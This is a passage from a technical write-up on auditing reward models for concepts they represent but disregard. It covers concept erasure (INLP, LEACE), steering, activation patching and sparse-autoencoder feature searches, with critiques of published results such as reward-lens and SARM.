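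Many judges write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and for these the calculation covers only the last step. A judge might write that a reference looks invented and base its verdict on that remark. If the auditor holds the written reasoning fixed, the reference itself could have no effect on the verdict, even though it caused the remark. So the auditor also has to let the judge write new reasoning for each edited answer and compare the verdicts.

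## Changing a concept inside the model and watching the score

The first two tests calculate a concept's direct effect on the score from the reward head and estimate its indirect effects with gradients. In the third test, the auditor changes the concept inside the model during a run and records the new score. The auditor can erase the concept from the hidden states, add more of it, or copy in hidden states from a run on another text. With any of these methods, the score can stay the same even though the model uses the concept, so most of the work is ruling out other explanations for an unchanged score.

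### Why readable information may go unused

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, using data in which a particular property could not help. For one experiment, they kept only the 69,652 training pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense gave no clue to the right answer. A probe on one of the resulting models still distinguished past from present tense with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for the same kind of model trained on equally many ordinary pairs and 50% for guessing.

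The tense labels came from a parser and matched an earlier set of labels only 89% of the time, so tense probably varied a little in the restricted data. But in further experiments with artificial data, probes also detected properties that occurred at random, with accuracy well above chance.

Much of the tense information came from the models' pretrained word vectors. When one model started from random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Reward models start from much larger pretrained networks, so a probe could still detect a concept that never varied in the preference data, simply because reward training did not remove it.

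A model can also fail to use information that would have helped. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, wrote prompts that give one key the value "apple" and, after some filler text, another key the value "banana", then ask for the first key's value. With 256 tokens of filler, the language model Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly only 20% of the time. On trials where it chose a wrong word from about 50 candidates, a linear probe on its final layer identified the right one 74% of the time, against 2% for chance. This was the highest of four results, all from the same model. The others, with longer filler, a harder task, or both, were 39%, 35% and 12%.

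Karim and colleagues describe the information as "present but not used". "Outweighed" may be more accurate, since the model gave the right answer on a fifth of the trials. The difference matters in an audit because an outweighed concept still moves the score.

### Erasing the concept

Ravichander and colleagues showed that their models didn't need tense, but they didn't remove it to see what would happen. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, ran this kind of test on BERT. They erased six grammatical properties from its final hidden states, one at a time, and measured how well it could still predict words. Their erasure method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), has three steps:

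1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the hidden states.
2. Remove from every state the directions that the classifier uses.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left, and repeat until the newest one does no better than always guessing the most common label.

Removing many directions damages a model whatever information they contain, so the control was to remove the same number of random directions. BERT's hidden states have 768 dimensions. All accuracies below are percentages.

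| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy before | After random removal | After erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 (11.4) | 738 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 (13.2) | 585 | 94.1 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 (31.8) | 264 | 94.1 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entity | 93.5 (86.1) | 133 | 94.0 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
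| Start of phrase | 85.1 (59.3) | 36 | 94.0 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of phrase | 83.1 (58.5) | 22 | 94.0 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

A probe easily detects phrase boundaries, but erasing them does no harm, as we would expect if the model disregarded them. The test can't show much about grammatical relations, because the control alone nearly destroys the model's performance. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the damage from erasure, but six properties are too few to establish that the two are unrelated.

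The result for phrase boundaries depends on the input. In the experiment above, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, erasing the start and end of phrases lowered accuracy by 0.6 and 1.1 points more than the random control did. These effects are small, but phrase boundaries would count as "disregarded" in both experiments only if the criterion allowed a fairly wide margin.

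Erasure can also remove more than the intended property. To check this, the researchers gave the model the correct labels as extra input and retrained its output layer. Accuracy returned to at least 92.7% for five properties but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so erasing grammatical relations had also removed other information.

### A smaller erasure and where to apply it

INLP removes the directions that a probe reads, which may differ from the directions along which the concept changes the state. LEACE, a 2023 method by Belrose and colleagues, uses both. Let z be the concept label, μ the average hidden state, Σ the covariance matrix of the states, and c the covariance of each entry of the state with z. With two labels, c points from one group's average state to the other's. LEACE replaces h by

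h′ = h − c · [u · (h − μ)] / (u · c), where u = Σ⁻¹c

The product u · (h − μ) is the best linear reading of the concept, and LEACE subtracts that amount along c. Afterwards the two groups have the same average state, and no linear probe can beat a constant guess on the data used for fitting. LEACE changes the states less, in average squared distance, than any other linear edit that achieves this.

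The two-number example from the previous section shows the difference. The state is h = (c + n, n), where c is now the amount of the concept and n is unrelated noise. Both average zero. The head is w = (1, 1), so the score is c + 2n. Correctly erasing the concept should leave a score of 2n.

| Method | State afterwards | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No change | (c + n, n) | c + 2n |
| INLP, one round | (c/2 + n, c/2 + n) | c + 2n |
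| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Removing the difference between group averages | (0, n) | n |
| LEACE | (n, n) | 2n |

After one round of INLP, the score hasn't changed, although each unit of the concept adds one point to it. After two rounds, the noise is also gone.

But an auditor learns nothing new by applying LEACE to the final hidden state. The change in the score is proportional to w · c, the covariance between the score and the concept label. If the auditor fits LEACE on contrastive pairs, that covariance is a quarter of the average score difference between the two texts, which the auditor has already measured by editing the texts. If that average is zero, LEACE leaves every text's score unchanged, even if the concept raises some scores and lowers others. If the auditor fits LEACE on naturally occurring answers, the covariance also includes the effects of everything that tends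 to accompany the concept.

The same algebra applies to simpler erasures. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, removed a single direction p, the normalised difference between two group averages, from the final hidden states of five reward models. The new score is

w · (h − α(p · h)p) + b = (w − α(w · p)p) · h + b

so erasing at the final layer is the same as editing the reward head. *BiasReducer* (2026) edits the head directly, subtracting a multiple of the direction that varies with an unwanted attribute across natural responses. Both methods can repair a reward model. To learn how a reward model uses a concept, an auditor has to erase it earlier, with some layers left between the erasure and the head.

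Fein and colleagues' experiments show two other ways to misread an erasure. One is to look only at benchmark accuracy, which can stay the same even when the erasure changes a model's preferences. All five models preferred a direct wrong answer to the same answer with "I'm not entirely sure" in front. Erasing the hedging direction reduced this preference in every model, but their average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% both before and after.

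The other mistake is to attribute the whole change to the intended concept. When Fein and colleagues erased directions for stated confidence, one Skywork model's preferred confidence labels tracked correctness better (the rank correlation rose from 0.182 to 0.386). In another Skywork model, the correlation fell from 0.350 to 0.129, so the erased directions had carried useful information. The researchers also could not reduce the models' agreement with users' wrong suggestions without reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other harm.

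### What survives an erasure

Linear erasure does nothing to a concept that the model encodes nonlinearly. In the earlier example of a mismatch between an author's field and a title's field, matching and mismatched references have the same average state, so c is zero and LEACE leaves every state unchanged. INLP stops before removing anything because its first classifier performs at chance. The score stays the same because neither method changed the states. *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (2025) also cites work showing that perfect erasure is often impossible without losing useful information.

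A small nonlinear probe trained on the states after erasure can reveal this problem. If the probe can still predict the concept, the null result applies only to the linearly encoded part of the concept.

Copies at other positions cause a similar problem. If the auditor erases the concept from the last token at layer 20, an attention head in layer 21 can copy it back from the citation's tokens. Later layers can also rebuild the concept from features that correlate with it. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse parts of speech from any one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers lost only 5.7 to 12.7 points of accuracy. Erasing them from a later layer lowered accuracy by 16.6 to 46.4 points.

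To block both routes, the auditor can erase the concept at every token from the citation onwards and repeat this after each later layer, refitting the erasure each time on the states left by the earlier ones. The auditor can then use a probe at the last layer to check whether the concept has come back. Each extra erasure risks removing something else, so the auditor should run the random-direction control with the same number of layers and positions. Erasing an irrelevant property, such as whether a reference's year is odd or even, is a good second control.

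### Adding a concept direction

Instead of removing a concept, the auditor can add it to texts that lack it. For invented references, this takes an answer with a real reference and shifts the hidden states at the reference's tokens towards those of invented ones:

h ← h + αkv

Here v is a unit vector pointing from the average state for real references to the average state for invented ones, k is the distance between those averages, and α is the dose. At α = 1, the shift equals the difference between the averages. The auditor fits v on separate texts, picks an early or middle layer, and records the score at several doses, including negative doses on answers that contain an invented reference. The auditor tests answers with and without invented references because any penalty may already be at its limit in one of the two groups.

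As a control, the auditor adds random vectors of the same length at the same tokens. Vectors built from shuffled labels are a stricter control, because they point in directions along which the model's real states vary. If adding the concept's vector changes the score by no more than the margin, the score doesn't respond to that form of the concept at that layer and dose. It may still respond to another form. For example, the average difference may mostly reflect unusual names, while another direction tracks whether the paper exists.

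*reward-lens* includes the main published experiment of this kind on reward models. The table gives the slopes mentioned in the previous section in full, for doses between −2 and 2 units. Each slope is the change in score per unit of a concept's vector.

| Concept | Skywork: cosine with w | Slope | Slope ÷ cosine | ArmoRM: cosine with average head | Slope | Slope ÷ cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
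| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 2.95 | 0.074 | 0.0034 | 0.05 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | 2.82 | −0.052 | −0.0032 | 0.06 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 2.92 | 0.080 | 0.0079 | 0.10 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 2.87 | 0.047 | 0.0040 | 0.09 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 2.93 | 0.062 | 0.0063 | 0.10 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 2.90 | 0.080 | 0.0063 | 0.08 |

The paper calls these slopes causal, but according to its appendix, the library by default takes each direction from the final layer and adds it back there, just before the normalisation and the reward head. This is why the slopes on Skywork only repeat the cosines. On ArmoRM the ratio between the two varies by a factor of two, probably because the cosine uses the plain average of 19 heads while the score uses the gate's weights. The experiment did not test, on either model, whether a concept present in the middle layers affects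 the score.

The positive values for both confidence and hedging on Skywork already suggested that the six directions share a component. The library's own text edits add to the doubt. A more authoritative tone or greater length lowered Skywork's score, while the confidence and verbosity directions raised it. Those tests used only two and three pairs respectively, so they are also weak evidence. The larger study by Fein and colleagues used pairs that differed only in the hedging phrase, and found that hedging lowered the score in all five models tested. These included newer Skywork models but not this one.

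Further calculations could settle whether the six vectors share a component. The cosine between the confidence and hedging vectors should be negative if they capture opposite concepts. The auditor can also subtract the average of the six vectors from each one and measure the slopes again. The experiment had no random-direction control, but random unit vectors on Skywork would give slopes with a standard deviation of about 2.9/64, or 0.045. All six slopes are far above that, but a vector that captured only the shared component would also have a slope far above it.

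### Swapping activations between two responses

The third intervention is activation patching, the exact method that attribution patching approximates. In the usual terms, which *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) also uses, the clean run supplies the activation and the corrupted run receives it. Researchers usually report the share of the original difference that the swap recovers:

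recovery = (r_patched − r_corrupted) / (r_clean − r_corrupted)

This ratio is useless for a concept that the reward model may ignore, because the clean and corrupted texts have nearly the same score. If their scores differ by 0.02 points and a swap changes the score by 0.4 points, the recovery is 2,000%. The auditor should report the change in points instead.

Replacing the whole residual stream at one layer, at every token, with the stream from the edited text gives the edited text's score, so it repeats the text edit. When a text edit leaves the score unchanged, the auditor can learn more by swapping one attention or MLP output at a time. If one swap lowers the score by 0.4 points and another raises it by 0.4, the edit had effects that cancelled.

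The auditor can also swap only the concept's direction, by moving h along v until v · h matches its value in the other run. As a control, the auditor should make the same swap along random directions and rescale each change to the length of the concept's change. Without rescaling, a random swap barely changes the state, because in 4,096 dimensions the difference between two states has only about 1/64 of its length along a typical random direction. For swaps of whole components, the control is a swap from a text with a different real reference.

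Swapping one component at a time can miss a cause that has a backup. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* criticizes interventions in general because changing one cause has no effect when another is enough on its own. Suppose two components each flag invented references, with values x₁ and x₂, and the penalty is max(x₁, x₂). If an answer has an invented reference, both flags are 1, and turning off either one leaves the penalty at 1. If the reference is real, both flags are 0, and turning on either one adds the whole penalty. If the penalty is instead min(x₁, x₂), only turning a flag off has an effect. The auditor should swap in both directions and also swap groups of components, especially when text edits change the score but internal changes seem not to.

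### The patching result in *reward-lens*

*reward-lens* is known mainly for finding that attribution does not predict the effects of patching. It measures attribution on about 695 preference pairs per model: 200 each for helpfulness, safety and correctness, and 95 for verbosity. In every model and dimension listed, the last MLP had one of the ten largest attributions in at least 192 of 200 pairs.

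The patching experiment is much smaller. It used the first pair in each of three dimensions, perhaps because patching all 64 attention and MLP components takes about half an hour per pair. The library computed the rank correlation between the size of each component's attribution and the size of its patching effect.

| Dimension | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.125 |
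| Safety | −0.067 | 0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

The *reward-lens* project page describes the correlations as never positive, but two of the six were positive. The paper calculates each p-value across the 64 components of one pair, so the p-values don't measure how much the result would vary between pairs. Each cell has only one pair, which isn't enough to tell whether −0.256 is typical of Skywork.

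Some disagreement should occur in any transformer, because attribution measures only a component's direct effect on the score. But on Skywork's helpfulness pair, replacing the first layer's MLP output changed the score by 30.31 points, nearly five times the average gap of 6.4 points between the two responses in such pairs. The replacement probably put the model into a state that neither response would produce.

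This is likely because the library matches the two responses token by token, up to the length of the shorter text, when it copies activations. After the shared prompt, the twentieth token of one response has no particular relation to the twentieth token of the other.

The copying can also create false zeros. The last MLPs had the largest attributions on that pair but almost no patching effect, which the paper attributes to parallel paths compensating. This can't be right for the very last MLP, because only the normalisation and the reward head come after it. Its attribution accounted for 5.60 points of the difference between the two responses, so swapping its output at the last token should have changed the score considerably. But if the response that supplies the activations is shorter, the library never replaces anything at the last token. Changes to the last MLP's output at earlier tokens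 can't reach the score, so the patching effect would be exactly zero whatever the MLP does.

The experiment therefore gives good reason not to rely on attribution alone, but its negative correlation is poor evidence about how the two methods relate. The experiment also ranked whole components rather than individual concepts. An MLP's output carries many concepts at once, and Skywork's ten highest-ranked components were largely the same for all four dimensions (pairwise overlaps of 0.82 to 1.00). A ranking of components can't show whether attribution would correctly identify whether a concept affects the score.

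A better test would use several dozen contrastive pairs whose references have equal numbers of tokens. For each pair, the auditor would estimate the concept's effect by attribution, then measure it by swapping only the concept's direction at matching tokens. The auditor would compare the two results in score points, because two methods can give the same ranking of concepts but different results for which ones fall within the margin.

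### Hidden states the model would never produce

Interventions can move hidden states away from their natural distribution, and mismatched swaps are an extreme case. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) compared natural hidden states with those produced by three common interventions: adding a difference between averages, replacing a state with its sparse autoencoder reconstruction, and swapping a learned subspace. All three moved the states further from the natural distribution than one sample of natural states was from another. This happened even with a single average direction, and even when the model's behaviour looked right.

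Such a shift can produce a false effect by activating parts of the network that ordinary text never activates. It can also produce a false null, for example by pushing a later layer into a range where its output barely changes. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* calls some divergences harmless, but an auditor shouldn't assume that a divergence is harmless just because its effect on the score is small.

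*reward-lens* has a check for unnatural states that partly relies on this assumption. It flags any state whose Mahalanobis distance from the average of natural states exceeds 2. This distance divides the deviation in each direction by the natural spread in that direction. The check then classifies a flagged state as harmless if the patch changed the score by less than a tenth of the original gap. For a gap of 6.4 points, that allows effects up to 0.64, which is larger than a reasonable margin for a disregarded concept. The distance threshold of 2 also looks wrong, because by the paper's formula a typical natural state in 4,096 dimensions is about √4,096 = 64 from the average. The check would therefore flag almost everything unless the code rescales the distance.

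The auditor can instead set the threshold from data, by measuring the distances of natural states not used in the fit and flagging only changed states whose distance exceeds, say, the 99th percentile. Estimating a covariance in 4,096 dimensions takes a great many texts, so it may be more practical to measure distance in the few hundred directions where the states vary most and check separately how far the state moved in the others. Keeping doses within the natural range and swapping between closely matched texts also reduce the risk.

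### When an unchanged score counts as evidence

Even with natural-looking states, the auditor has to show that the intervention changed the concept. The simplest check is to train a probe on natural states at a later layer and apply it after the intervention. After the auditor adds the invented-reference direction at layer 12, a probe at layer 20 should classify real references as invented. If it doesn't, the change probably faded before layer 20, and the unchanged score is no evidence that the model doesn't use the concept. The check works best if the auditor didn't use the probe's direction for the intervention.

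A positive control tests whether a change at the edited layer can affect the score. Hedging is a good candidate if text edits show that the reward model penalises it. The auditor adds a hedging direction at the same layer, on the tokens of the sentence that contains the reference, at a natural dose. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (Truong, 2026) notes that earlier work requires researchers to predict the direction of the change in advance. Here, adding the hedging direction should lower the score, and subtracting the same vector from a hedged answer should raise it.

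Suppose the hedging direction lowers the score by 1.2 points, while the invented-reference direction changes it by 0.03, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.11. If we treat changes smaller than 0.2 as negligible, this is good evidence that this form of the invented-reference concept has no meaningful effect on the score for these texts. If the hedging direction had also left the score unchanged, the more likely explanation would be that the intervention doesn't work at that layer.

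## Searching for disregarded concepts with sparse autoencoders

Text edits, probes and interventions all test concepts that the auditor has already named, so an auditor who never thinks of invented references won't test for them. With a sparse autoencoder, the auditor can first split the hidden states into thousands of features, then find out what each one stands for and whether it affects the score. Movva and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to text embeddings from an unrelated model, but an auditor would train one on the reward model's own hidden states, which may encode concepts that the embeddings lack.

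### Training a sparse autoencoder

A hidden state of 4,096 numbers can represent far more than 4,096 concepts if only a few of them occur in any one text. The concepts' directions then overlap a little, which researchers call superposition, and single numbers in the state don't correspond to single concepts. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the directions. Its encoder turns a hidden state h into M activations, and its decoder uses them to build an approximation ĥ:

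z = ReLU(W(h − b) + c)

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_M d_M + b

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so each feature is either off or active to some degree. Each dᵢ is a direction, usually of length one. M is much larger than the number of dimensions, by a factor of roughly 4 to 32 in most of the reward-model studies below. Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_M)

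averaged over a large number of hidden states. The squared error pushes towards an accurate copy, and the penalty pushes towards using few features. Many recent versions drop the penalty and keep only the K largest activations. Nobody has to label the texts.

Features tend to match recurring properties of text because the autoencoder rebuilds each internal state from a few features, and it can do this efficiently by reusing the same features across many states. But a feature may not match anything a person would recognise. To describe a feature, the auditor collects the texts on which it is most active and asks a language model what they have in common.

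These descriptions can be wrong. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature that activates on the asterisks and underscores that mark emphasis in Markdown. Its automatic label was "references to data structures and functions used in programming". An auditor who trusted that label and found that the feature had no effect would report that the reward model ignores references to code, when the finding was about Markdown emphasis. Auditors should therefore check whether each description predicts the feature's activations on new texts, as Movva and colleagues did.

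### How much each feature can add to the score

Let h be the final hidden state after normalisation, and let ε = h − ĥ be the reconstruction error. With a linear reward head, the score is

r = Σ (w · dᵢ)zᵢ + w · ε + constant

*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses this sum as a scorecard for a reward model. The coefficient w · dᵢ is the same for every text, so multiplying it by the feature's activation range gives the most the feature normally adds to or subtracts from the score. A reasonable range runs from zero to the 99th percentile of the feature's activations on texts where it is active. The features in this table are invented, and the margin is 0.2 points.

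| Description | Responses where active | Activation range | Coefficient | Largest usual contribution | Candidate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered list | 30% | 12 | 0.050 | 0.60 | No, it can move the score |
| Book cited without a page number | 2% | 15 | −0.020 | −0.30 | No, it can move the score |
| Named court case | 4% | 9 | 0.006 | 0.05 | Yes |
| No clear pattern | 11% | 6 | 0.004 | 0.02 | No, nobody can say what it is |
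| None, never active | 0% | 0 | 0.090 | 0 | No, it represents nothing |

Features that are negligible one at a time may matter together. Suppose 100 active features can each raise or lower the score by 0.05 points. The changes typically add up to about √100 × 0.05 = 0.5 points if their signs are random, but to 5 points if they all have the same sign. So the auditor should also remove all the candidates at once and check that the change in score stays within the margin.

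The term w · ε is the part of the score that no feature accounts for. The training loss penalises errors equally in every direction, so a dictionary can reconstruct the hidden state well overall and still miss some of the score. Sun and colleagues measured this on a Skywork reward model by replacing the hidden states at one layer with their reconstructions. In layers 0 to 9, the score moved by 0.65 to 1.14 points, several times a margin of 0.2. They used dictionaries from the base language model, and one trained on the reward model would probably do better.

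The error can also hide a concept. For a contrastive pair, the change in score splits exactly into the features' part and the error's part:

Δr = Σ (w · dᵢ)Δzᵢ + w · Δε

If an invented reference barely changes any feature but lowers the error term w · ε by 0.4 points, the reward model uses the concept but the dictionary does not capture it. The auditor should calculate w · ε for every pair and treat it as one more feature.

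Beigi and colleagues reduce the problem by adding a second penalty to the training loss, λ(w · h − w · ĥ)², which penalizes reconstruction errors along the reward head's weight vector. This is meant to direct the dictionary's capacity toward features that influence the score. That suits a search for reward hacking, but an auditor looking for disregarded concepts needs capacity for the rest of the hidden state. A small λ is a compromise, but it is safer to train two dictionaries, one with the penalty and one without.

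Beigi and colleagues' results are less useful here than their formulas. They had no access to the original reward model, so they trained a second network to explain how a policy's responses had changed during training. A concept that the original model represented but ignored would have had little effect on those responses, so nothing in its training would have led the second network to learn it.

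### From thousands of features to a short list

The full search has five steps:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the reward model's hidden states, using responses like those the policy will produce. Do this for the state that enters the reward head and for at least one middle layer, since some concepts never reach the last token.
2. Calculate each feature's largest usual contribution. At the final layer this is the coefficient times the activation range. At a middle layer there is no fixed coefficient, so the auditor estimates the effect with attribution patching.
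3. Keep the features that are active on enough texts to test, have a description that predicts their activations, and fall below the margin.
4. Remove each remaining feature during a run on new texts and record the score. An equivalence test then shows whether the effect lies within the margin.
5. Turn the description into a concept, build contrastive pairs for it, and put it through the text edits and probes of the earlier sections.

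The removal in step 4 should replace h with h − zᵢdᵢ at every token, which leaves the reconstruction error in place. At the final layer, this mostly repeats the calculation in step 2 and adds only the effect of the normalisation, so removals at middle layers are more informative.

To remove features, Sun and colleagues instead set the chosen activations to zero, ran the decoder, and replaced the hidden state with its output. This discards the reconstruction error along with the features, so a change in score could come from either. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), a study of how small rewordings flip a model's preferences, used the same kind of replacement and included a control that shows how much discarding the error matters.

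The study collected pairs that one reward model had ranked correctly until a paraphrase reversed the order. Suppressing 200 selected features restored the right order in 35.4% of these pairs, but suppressing 200 random features restored it in 34.8%. Suppressing the random features also reversed the order of 13.3% of the original pairs. Since 200 features are about 1% of the dictionary's 16,384, most of this disturbance probably came from replacing the hidden states. Paraphrasing had also stopped as soon as a pair's order flipped, which left many pairs so close to a tie that a small disturbance could flip them back.

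An auditor will also have far too many candidates. If 90% of 16,384 features fall below the margin, more than 14,000 remain, and most will represent things nobody wants the score to depend on, such as the names of months. A language model can rate each description against the developer's guidelines so that people review only the features that ought to affect the score. The search for unlisted concepts then depends partly on a list again, but a guideline such as "penalise unreliable sources" is broad enough to pick out features its writers never had in mind.

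### Early work on features that matter

In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) trained sparse autoencoders on small language models already trained on feedback, then used the autoencoders' outputs to predict that feedback. They studied only the five layers that the feedback training had changed most. The language models were policies, and a policy's hidden states can't show which concepts a reward model represents but doesn't use in its score.

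In 2024, two researchers trained sparse autoencoders on six layers of a reward model built from the language model GPT-J, with about 32,000 features per layer. Removing every feature in turn would have taken too long, so they used attribution patching to estimate the effect of each removal, then removed only the 300 features with the largest estimated effects, one at a time.

Some features had large effects. Removing one for the phrase "I don't know" raised a response's score from 4.79 to 6.02. Others responded to web addresses, repeated text, exchanges of thanks, and an assistant conceding that the user was right. The researchers checked these features with new prompts and found, for instance, that adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a plain answer about the capital of France raised the answer's score.

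They remarked that most features did not matter for the score, but they catalogued only those that did. The remark is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. They never tested about 99% of a layer's features by removing them, and attribution patching can miss real effects. They also estimated effects only on the 2,000 preference pairs with the largest score gaps, out of roughly 155,000. A feature that matters when two good answers are close could look irrelevant on those pairs.

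One of the two has since mentioned features for film titles and famous people's names that they "couldn't get to work", and suspected that these belonged to a larger group of features for items in a list. These could be disregarded features, or the attempts could have failed for some other reason.

### A reward model whose weights can be read directly

SARM, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in August 2025, builds the features into the reward model itself. They first trained a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer of a Llama language model, using about a billion tokens of web text and only the last token of each sentence. They then replaced all later layers with the encoder and a linear head on its feature activations. Finally, they froze the encoder and trained the remaining layers and the head on 80,000 preference pairs.

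The score is r = Σ zᵢwᵢ, with no reconstruction error, because the head receives only the activations zᵢ. Anything in the hidden state that the encoder doesn't pick up cannot affect the score. There are also no later layers to transform the features, so an auditor can sort them by |wᵢ| times activation range and inspect the lowest-ranked ones.

This design did not reduce the model's performance. On RewardBench 2, the 4.3-billion-parameter version scored 73.6 overall, ahead of GPT-4.1 at 72.3 and an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model at 71.8. On factuality, the category closest to invented references, it scored 68.5, below GPT-4.1's 82.9.

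Zhang and colleagues also varied the design. The rows for the smaller model use a 28-layer Llama with 3 billion parameters.

| Change | Overall score on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
| Full design, larger model | 73.6 |
| Autoencoder trained on all tokens | 71.5 |
| Random layer of equal size instead of the trained encoder | 68.4 |
| Full design, smaller model (encoder at layer 14) | 62.5 |
| Encoder at layer 7 | 36.2 |
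| Encoder at layer 21 | 64.2 |
| Dictionary 8 to 32 times the hidden size | 62.5 to 63.9 |
| 48 to 240 active features | 62.0 to 62.9 |

The trained encoder clearly helps. But quadrupling the dictionary's size hardly changed the benchmark score, even though a larger dictionary would normally contain features that a smaller one lacks. A good score is therefore no evidence that a dictionary covers the concepts an auditor cares about.

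Zhang and colleagues sorted features into positive and negative, according to whether their activation was associated with human preference, and presented ten examples, such as ethical considerations and harmful advice. They did not describe the features with low weights. The weights of the ten examples range in size from 0.00035 to 0.00089. Weights this small can still affect the score because each is multiplied by an activation, so an auditor can't judge whether a weight is near zero without also knowing the activation ranges.

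A weight in SARM can also be near zero for several reasons. Raters may not have cared about the concept, or the feature may never have differed between the two responses in a training pair, in which case its weight keeps its initial value. The same happens with a dead feature, which is almost never active. The auditor can tell these cases apart by checking how often the feature was active in the preference data and how often it differed between paired responses.

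Even a feature with a weight of zero can change the score slightly. SARM keeps only the K most active features, so when a zero-weight feature enters that set, it displaces the weakest one and removes that feature's contribution to the score. The effect should usually be small, but the auditor should still check low-weight features with text edits.

### Whether features keep their meaning

What SARM's features respond to can change during reward training, even though the encoder is frozen. Feature i is active when the hidden state lies far enough along a fixed direction, but reward training changes the layers that produce the hidden state, and the loss doesn't penalise such changes. If having an existing feature respond to flattery instead of formal greetings would lower the loss, training can move the hidden states of flattering texts towards that feature's direction.

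The random-layer result suggests that this adaptation can be substantial. A random layer has no meaningful features at the start, yet the model built on it scored 68.4. If Zhang and colleagues froze the random layer as they did the trained encoder, the layers below must have learned to fit their output to arbitrary directions.

Their published descriptions don't have this problem, because they collected the texts for those descriptions after reward training. An auditor who borrowed descriptions from the original sparse autoencoder would have less reason to trust them. If drift left features with mixed meanings, a concept could also be spread over many features with small weights and look disregarded.

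Zhang and colleagues reported no test for drift, but an auditor could easily run one by passing the same few thousand texts through the original language model and SARM, applying the frozen encoder to both models' hidden states, and correlating each feature's activations across the two models. A correlation near 1 means the feature still activates on the same texts, while a low correlation means the feature needs a new description. Measuring how well the original decoder reconstructs SARM's hidden states would show how far those states have moved overall.

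### Selecting features by activation instead of effect

Three other studies selected features by how their activations differed between texts, and only afterwards looked at what happened to the reward model. Sun and colleagues did this, as did *Preference Instability in Reward Models* and *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which studied safety.

| Study | Source of the hidden states | Features selected | Criterion |
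|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Their own reward models, three-quarters of the way through | 32 | Activation differs most between preferred and rejected responses, and GPT-4o rates the feature as highly relevant to safety |
| Sun and colleagues | The base language model, applied to layers 0 to 9 of reward models | 10 | Activation rises consistently when a response has Markdown formatting |
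| *Preference Instability in Reward Models* | Four reward models, layer 12 | 200 | Activation rises most when a change to the text reverses the preference |

Shi and colleagues measured the contrast with

sᵢ = (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻) / (hᵢ⁺ + hᵢ⁻ + C)

where hᵢ⁺ and hᵢ⁻ are a feature's total activations over all preferred and all rejected responses, and C keeps rarely active features from getting extreme values. The top feature of 16,384 had a contrast of 0.59 in size and responded to harmful, explicit or discriminatory content. GPT-4o rated most of the 100 features with the strongest contrast as highly relevant to safety, while its ratings of 100 random features were spread widely. These ratings seem reliable, since human raters gave the same score for over 80% of 500 features. When Shi and colleagues used the selected features to find and drop questionable preference pairs, a newly trained reward model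 did better on safety tests.

The contrast doesn't involve the reward head, so a feature can differ strongly between preferred and rejected responses without affecting the score, for instance because another feature carries the same information. A feature with zero contrast can also have a large effect. The auditor could therefore calculate both the contrast and the largest usual contribution.

| | Can move the score beyond the margin | Cannot |
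|---|---|---|
| Differs between preferred and rejected responses | The score depends on something that goes with raters' choices | The score leaves out something that goes with raters' choices |
| Does not differ on average | The score depends on something the labels gave little reason to use | Raters ignored it, or it never varied within a pair |

Invented references would probably fall in the bottom right if raters never opened them. A developer could use the features in the top right to improve the reward model without collecting new labels, unless those features merely duplicate others.

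Sun and colleagues' ten features did affect the score. Across six reward models, suppressing them raised accuracy by an average of 7.3 points on RM-Bench pairs where the wrong answer has the better formatting, and lowered it by 5.1 points where the right answer does. By design, the selection could find only features related to formatting, and Sun and colleagues did not look for formatting features that reward models ignore.

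In a transfer experiment, Sun and colleagues took ten features selected on a Skywork model and suppressed them in a reward model from the Tulu family, which shares the same base architecture. The Tulu model's accuracy on the easy pairs fell from 91.9% to 54.2%. Suppressing the ten features selected on the Tulu model itself had lowered it only to 86.4%. They conclude that the models share formatting features but depend on them to different degrees. So if a feature has no effect in one reward model, an auditor still has to test it in the next, even when both come from the same language model.

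*Preference Instability in Reward Models* divides features by how much their difference between the two responses shifts under a harmless change to the text. This difference shifts a lot for unstable features and hardly at all for stable ones. The paper points out that the stable group mixes features that track real quality with features that carry no useful signal, so stability alone doesn't identify disregarded concepts. The unstable group may also contain disregarded features, because an activation can change without moving the score.

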